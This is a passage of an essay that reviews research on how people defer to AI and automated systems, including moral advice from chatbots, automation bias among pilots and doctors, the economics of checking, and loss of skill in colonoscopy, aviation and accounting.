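A patient who trusts a cardiologist benefits from the scrutiny of other cardiologists, who can follow the doctor's reasoning and object to it, even if the patient understands none of it. As Hardwig noted, an expert's bias matters less to fellow experts, who can test his arguments for themselves. Leah lacks this protection if nobody can follow how the system she trusts reaches its answers, because then nobody in the chain of trust has the evidence.

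That contrast needs some qualification. No single physicist understood all of the experiment with 99 authors, although each step was understood by someone. And doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it reduced pain. People can rely on a method's good track record instead of an explanation when they can see whether it succeeds without understanding it. In ethics they usually can't, because telling whether a moral answer is right takes moral judgement. So an opaque adviser is riskier in ethics than in medicine, and riskier for Leah than for Ruth.

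A stronger reply is that a system can explain and teach. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a view among scholars that AI advisers should help users examine dilemmas and reason independently rather than give verdicts. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that if a user judges the reasons on their merits, it doesn't matter whether the system that produced them cares about truth. For the purpose of learning, it also doesn't matter whether the system reached its answer by the reasoning it gives. Ruth used her machine as a teacher, and nothing about the machine prevented Daniel from doing the same.

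So the loss is avoidable, but only if people use the explanations. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that many won't, because reliable answers remove the incentive to understand. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Neither claim is based on measurements, but researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to moral advice from AI.

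### Experiments on moral advice from AI

People rate moral advice from AI highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo or by other people, and rated the model's slightly higher. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers did not tell them that some of the advice came from AI, though many participants guessed.

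The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read an answer quickly may not appreciate what Appiah thought about at length. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this by recruiting academics and clergy as well as business students and laypeople. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. Raters who saw both answers without labels preferred the AI's in 57 per cent of choices. The experts preferred it in 55.5 per cent, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

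Style may explain part of such results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them the source, and the participants generally preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by people. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, pointed out that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributed the preference to the model's writing style.

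Even a perfectly fair rating would measure approval rather than correctness. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral advice with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. These ratings therefore can't establish that Ruth's machine exists, although they suggest that many people would believe it did.

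People were also less likely to prefer AI advice when they knew it came from an AI. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people dilemmas from the same column. Those who had seen no advice were asked whose they would prefer to receive, and they chose AI over a human expert 27.4 per cent of the time. The others read both answers and said which was more useful. They chose the AI's 46.8 per cent of the time when the sources were labelled and 53.7 per cent when they were not. The jump from 27 to 47 per cent is hard to interpret because the questions differed. The effect of the labels is clearer, since both groups read the same advice and answered the same question.

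*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) likewise found that people agreed less with judgements they believed came from AI, whether or not the judgements actually did. But the participants had to guess the source, and some may have guessed AI because they already disliked the judgement.

Distrust of AI doesn't necessarily stop people from following it. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of these answers to each American participant, who had to judge a dilemma about a runaway trolley. Of 1,851 recruits, they analysed the 767 who could later identify both the advice and the adviser. The advice shifted these participants' judgements, and telling them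 that it came from a chatbot made almost no difference. The advice even reversed the majority view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made also differed according to which advice they had read, so they had underestimated its effect. Each session lasted about five minutes and the model was two weeks old, so the experiment can't show how much influence better models have on people who use them for years.

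Landes and colleagues come closest to testing whether people use the reasons they are given. Participants faced everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. In one study, they trusted a human philosopher more than a language model, but the same advice persuaded them equally whichever source it was attributed to. In another, they talked to a real model that the researchers had made helpful or inept, and its earlier performance did not affect how much its later advice persuaded them. In the last study, the model gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd ones may have persuaded them less.

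If those results hold up, people were neither deferring well nor learning well. Hardwig and Zagzebski defend deference to a source that one has grounds to think reliable, yet these participants took little account of how the model had performed. Hills wants people to respond to reasons, but giving these participants good ones made no measurable difference. This looks a little like automation bias, although the participants did notice nonsense. More charitably, a bare recommendation in such familiar dilemmas may remind people of reasons they already know. Such a reminder would work for Ruth, and perhaps for Daniel, but not for Leah.

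The influence of a machine's advice may not last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice in military decisions, found that robot teammates shifted people's moral choices as effectively as human advisers did, even after people had worked with the robots for a long time. But people often moved back towards their original preferences once they heard different advice. They had formed those preferences before they met the robot, whereas someone who grew up with its advice might have no earlier preferences to return to.

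## How people stop checking automated systems

Since the early 1990s, researchers have planted errors in automated systems and counted how many users catch, at first with flight simulators and lately with language models. They can do this for a cockpit or a clinic because there is usually a correct answer. Someone who takes moral advice from a chatbot, however, may never find out whether it was right.

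Psychologists call it an error of omission when a pilot fails to act because the system gives no warning, for instance when an engine overheats and the pilot never looks at the temperature gauge. In an error of commission, the pilot acts on a wrong message, such as a false fire warning that leads the pilot to shut down a healthy engine although the gauges read normal. Automation complacency mostly leads to omissions, whereas automation bias leads to both, since people may rely on the absence of a warning as well as on the system's advice.

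### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for the rest the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, so consistency seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

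When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness, since people with three tasks tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be doing.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes how 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was usually reliable, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action. The instruments were always right, and every participant could see them. When the aid failed in either way, the students who had it used less of the information available to them and did far worse than those who had only the instruments.

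Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They found that both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome this. Automation bias also affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and the review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They explained both failures largely by attention. For example, a person may look at a gauge that contradicts the automated aid without taking in the reading.

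These experiments typically lasted hours. People can evidently become complacent within one session, but experiments this short can't show whether someone who supervises the same system for years grows more careless or learns its weak points.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

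In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

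The figure for wrong answers overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without it. People working alone solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who could consult the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, so right answers raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points and wrong answers lowered it by about 14. On these figures, the chatbot would help people on average as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it were right half the time, they would solve about 51 per cent of the puzzles.

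In one study, participants who could use a chatbot to solve puzzles became worse at judging when they might be wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for those without the chatbot, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot got more of the puzzles wrong.

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from using a calculator, where the user hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem. Their experiments recorded only people's answers, so they can't distinguish people who stopped thinking from people who read the AI's justification and found it convincing. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and in the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A 30-second limit per puzzle made little difference in a second experiment, where people followed 72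 per cent of the wrong answers they asked for with the limit and 75 per cent without it.

### Doctors and planted errors

People might be more careful in their own profession than with puzzles, which are unfamiliar and have no consequences. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

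NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations. Those with the flawed version scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. The damage in the three flawed cases was probably greater than these averages suggest. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

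Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

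Novices and veterans scored almost the same when the system's suggestions were correct. A hospital that looked only at results while the system worked would have had little idea who could catch its errors. A generation of veterans could therefore retire and leave novices in charge without any visible fall in performance until the system failed.

Doctors do better in some trials without planted errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. General cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and cardiologists who supervised it usually caught them. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall than those working without it. The 6.5 per cent figure leaves out any fabrications the general cardiologists didn't notice.

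Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups' notes, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

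In the experiments with planted errors, the systems were wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of the test cases, an artificially high rate. Someone who uses a system that rarely errs loses less by trusting it, but also gets fewer reminders to check it.

### When not checking is rational

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Checking a system can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 cases, each error costs $500, and checking a case costs $1. Checking a million cases would cost $1,000,000 and prevent at most 1,000 errors, which would have cost $500,000.

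In general, checking every case pays only if

error rate × loss per error > cost of a check.

With these figures, checking is worth its cost only if the error rate exceeds 1 in 500. Suppose the rate rises to 1 in 100, perhaps because the supplier has updated the system or the cases have changed. A million cases will then contain 10,000 errors, which will cost $5,000,000, five times the cost of checking. People who stopped checking made the correct decision at the time, but without checks they don't find out that the error rate has risen and that they should start again.

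Sampling solves much of this problem. An organisation could check 1,000 random cases for $1,000. It should expect to find one error at the old error rate and ten at the new rate. If it investigates whenever it finds four or more, it has about a 99 per cent chance of noticing the rise, and only about a 2 per cent chance of investigating when the rate hasn't changed. So it is rational to leave most cases unchecked, but not all. A person who handles only 50 cases a year can't do this alone, because even at the higher rate they would see an error only about once every two years.

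Sampling also requires people who can recognise an error. If users have lost that skill by deferring to the system, they have to relearn the subject or hire someone who knows it. Suppose this raises the cost of a check from $1 to $10. Checking every case would then save money only if the error rate exceeded 1 in 50, so people who considered only the cost would leave the 1-in-100 system unchecked, even if they knew its error rate.

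The calculation changes again if most of the loss falls on someone else. If an agency bears only $5 of each $500 loss, checking a million cases at the higher error rate would cost it $1,000,000 and save it $50,000. It has no financial reason to check until the system is wrong in one case out of five, even though the public is losing millions.

According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In ten per cent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. Doctors don't ignore such harm, because they care about their patients and can be sued, but the patients bear it. In public administration, the failures of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments,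 harmed people with far less power than the organisations accusing them.

### What makes people check

Payment and feedback made people check more in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they asked the system for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

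Participants who received rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. The rewards and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42 to 64 per cent, but this group solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points and the other group's by about 12. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that people who are willing to think hard may still think less when an answer is available. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few people outside a laboratory learn at once whether they were right.

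Warnings about particular cases can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

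The ratings came from three other language models, so machines largely determined where the doctors should look. This is useful as long as the models don't make the same mistakes. But a doctor who checks more carefully only when the light is red has delegated the monitoring too, and may be no better prepared for an error that all the models miss.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explaining an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Giving users a source they can read in a minute may therefore help more than giving them a persuasive explanation.

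Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's result suggests that it may also help to keep people from getting used to steady performance. An organisation can do this without making the system itself worse by inserting known errors and telling users afterwards whether they caught them. Airport X-ray software does something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage.

### When people reject good advice

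People also reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a program make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human. They called this algorithm aversion. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

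In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. The doctors with access evidently failed to benefit from much of what the model could do. Distrust may partly explain this, but they may also have been unskilled at asking the model questions.

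False alarms are another reason to ignore a system. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases. If only one case in 10,000 is a real fault, about 100 out of every 101 alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms is responding to evidence, even though one of them will eventually be real.

People tend to stop checking an automated system when it works steadily, its errors are hard to see, and other tasks compete for their attention. They tend to reject its advice when they have seen it fail, when it often gives false alarms, or when they are experts confident in their own judgement. Their response also depends on whether they have already asked for advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they reported less trust in AI than the rest.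 When participants did consult it, they usually accepted its answer.

Some experts will always insist on deciding for themselves, but this algorithm aversion may not be enough to protect a society from excessive deference. Medical Economics also reports that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a human to check its work significantly lowered performance. A hospital that goes by average results then has a reason to remove the human check, whatever its doctors prefer. Experts' resistance also depends on having their own judgement to compare with the machine's. The inexperienced radiologists were much less able to form one, and they classified only a fifth of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were wrong.

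## Skills that practitioners lose

Doctors and pilots can take over from a failing system only if they still have the skill it replaced. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can erode that skill. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, mostly the routine ones, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets little practice in ordinary conditions before having to handle the most difficult ones. Bainbridge concluded that this operator needs more skill than someone who did the work by hand.

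She also saw that reliability makes this problem worse, because operators stay in practice when a system fails every week, but a system that fails every ten years may need a large training budget. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

Bainbridge based this claim on what psychologists knew about memory and on experience in industry. To measure the loss of skill, researchers need to compare what the same people can do unaided before and after they start using a system. Studies of colonoscopy have come closest to making this comparison.

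### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video live and mark possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which this rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without.

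*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres had installed an AI system in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

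The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. In examinations without AI assistance, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of everything else that changed between autumn and winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remained.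 The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and doctors with more patients may have hurried.

The results with the AI switched on are also hard to explain as a simple loss of unaided skill. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. If the AI had only taken over part of their work, the assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old one. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully with or without the AI. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

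Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, stresses that the best performers declined most. The highest initial rate at any centre, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the rates at the two centres that started at about 22 per cent fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had a lucky quarter will usually have a more ordinary one next. But that doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres, because nobody had chosen them for having a good quarter.

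Even if the AI caused the fall, doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI. That would be a bad habit rather than a lost skill, and it might disappear once doctors stopped using the system.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether doctors lost skill after using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2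 per cent afterwards. For seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but the difference between the first and last phases was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

A modest loss of skill is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. Some critics say AI mainly helps doctors find growths smaller than 5 millimetres. If so, the researchers' measure would have missed a loss of skill at finding those.

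*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years and 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others did not get worse. However, three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

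The detection rate may not measure the skill that matters most. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. They suggest the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that both groups had few cancers and that differences between the patients are a likelier explanation.

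Regular use of AI may make experienced doctors less watchful on days without it, but these studies don't show that doctors lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The longest study lasted less than four years.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have long used automation. An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls, a flight director shows pilots which way to steer, and a flight management computer keeps track of the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied which of these systems they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

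The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. With both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed off course on one of 48 arrival assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven. With all the automation on, they never strayed off course and missed the speed on four. The differences were not statistically significant, even though only two of the pilots said they practised flying with both systems off even occasionally.

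The pilots' thinking skills held up less well. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but on five of 32 occasions they missed an assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also gave them false instrument readings after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally reveal them. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems navigating and recognising failures than handling the aircraft. Pilots in this situation have to keep track in their heads of where they are and where they should be going, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

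The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had drifted from the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7 per cent when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was in use. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

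These pilots hadn't taken the same test years earlier, so the experiment doesn't directly show that they got worse. An older experiment, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), did measure forgetting. They trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees still handled the controls well but had become significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures.

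Hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots use automation for much of each flight, but they also make fewer landings each month, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to automation.

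People often cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 as an example of deskilling. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall.

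The accident fits Bainbridge's description of an operator who has to take over suddenly in the worst conditions. It is weaker evidence that pilots lose skills, because the BEA found that the crew had not been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They may never have had the skill they needed. The aircraft's design also contributed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong.

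### Accountants without their software

In the best-known case from office work, a group of accountants had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when their firm withdrew the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues first described the case in 2018 and analysed it further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

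The software dealt with fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that a company uses for years. If a company buys a machine for $100,000 and expects it to last ten years, it can record a tenth of the price as a cost each year. After four years, the machine is worth $60,000 on its books. If the company then sells it for $50,000, it has to record a loss of $10,000. Software can make all these entries. An accountant who only checks that it has run may forget how to make them, and perhaps why a sale that brought in $50,000 counts as a loss.

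Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a case in which reliance on software reinforced itself. As staff relied on it, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. This made them more dependent on it, and the loss of skill went largely unnoticed while the software was running.

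The case suggests that people can lose the skills needed for an entire task over a decade, whereas the colonoscopy studies concern one part of a doctor's job over months or a few years. But the evidence comes from a single firm, and nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some of them had presumably retired in the more than ten years that followed, and their replacements may never have done the work by hand.

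### Which skills fade fastest

Pilots kept their ability to control an aircraft better than their ability to work out where it was. This may be because someone steering by hand sees and corrects errors at once, whereas someone who forgets a step in a procedure may get no reminder. The amount of practice could also explain the difference. Many pilots in the 2014 experiment still flew with the autopilot off from time to time, but none of them navigated without the computer. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that the kind of skill matters, because its participants stopped practising all the skills at the same time.

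Colonoscopy requires a third kind of skill, the ability to notice something small in a moving image. Experienced doctors may keep this skill but stop paying attention. A hospital can't tell from one month's results whether a doctor has lost the skill or become inattentive, because the doctor would miss adenomas in either case. An inattentive doctor may only need a reason to concentrate, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

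Proofs and arguments are more like navigation than like steering, so these results suggest that theoretical knowledge is also at risk. The risk is smaller than it first appears because the pilots had mostly forgotten procedures, which people who understand a subject can sometimes work out again. An accountant who knows why companies spread the cost of a machine over several years could probably reconstruct the entries with some effort. The studies measured whether practitioners could still do a task, but not whether they could still explain it.

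People who have lost a skill can recover it more easily than beginners can learn it. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that he could relearn lists of syllables he had forgotten in less time than he had needed to learn them. He tested only himself, and professional judgement is more complicated than a list of syllables. Still, his result gives a reason to expect a lapsed expert to improve quickly with practice, if somebody notices the lapse while the expert is still working.

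### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone suffers for it, because calculators are cheap and rarely fail, and the answer is easy to check by multiplying it by itself.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be moving their effort to other tasks, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame can spend more time exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, reallocation is unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, degraded or misleading. They also claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study shows only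 that doctors found fewer adenomas without AI and gives no evidence that they got better at anything else.

A skill can also be useful for things the tool wasn't designed to do. In a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that AI improves the detection of adenomas but not of serrated polyps, another kind of growth. A doctor who waits for the AI to mark something, instead of searching systematically, may miss the serrated polyps. Doctors would still need to be able to search even if the AI found every adenoma.

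A low failure rate can also be misleading if all the failures happen together. If one accountant's software breaks down, a colleague whose software works can help, but if the whole profession uses the same system and it goes down, colleagues can help only if they still know how to work without it. The case for keeping a skill therefore depends on whether failures happen one at a time, how much harm a delay would do and how quickly people could relearn the skill. An accounting firm can usually take a few weeks to relearn a skill, but a flight crew may have only a few minutes.

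### Practice as a remedy

Aviation authorities already require practice, and some of their rules are consistent with research on forgetting. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying. To fly on instruments, which demands more thinking, they must have practised within the past six months. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until 2019 to provide pilots with simulator practice in flying arrivals and departures by hand, coping with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from stalls.

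It is hard to tell whether such rules prevent accidents, because aircraft and procedures have improved at the same time. The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests that practice keeps hand-flying precise. But pilots who turn off the autopilot while the computer still plots their route aren't practising navigation, which held up less well than hand-flying. A rule that requires only hand-flying may therefore do little to protect navigation, the skill that needs more protection.

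In medicine, both letters about the Polish study recommend scheduled sessions with the AI switched off, and Siddique makes a similar suggestion. But the Polish doctors were already doing 47 per cent of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. The Japanese doctors also continued to do many examinations without AI, and their unaided rate did not fall. If the Polish fall was real, alternating between working with and without AI is not enough to prevent it, at least in the first few months. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

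A mathematical model helps show how much practice might be enough. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), Park, Kim and Han describe a person's unaided skill as a number H between 0 and 1. D is the share of the work that the person hands over to AI. The skill then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The first term describes what the person gains by practising on the remaining work, and the second what is lost through disuse. The skill settles where the two cancel out. Ignoring the small constant 0.01, this happens at

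H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D).

If people do a fifth of the work themselves, D is 0.8 and D/(1 − D) is 4, so the skill survives only if they learn more than four times as fast as they forget. It settles at 0.6 if they learn ten times as fast as they forget, but sinks almost to zero if they learn only three times as fast.

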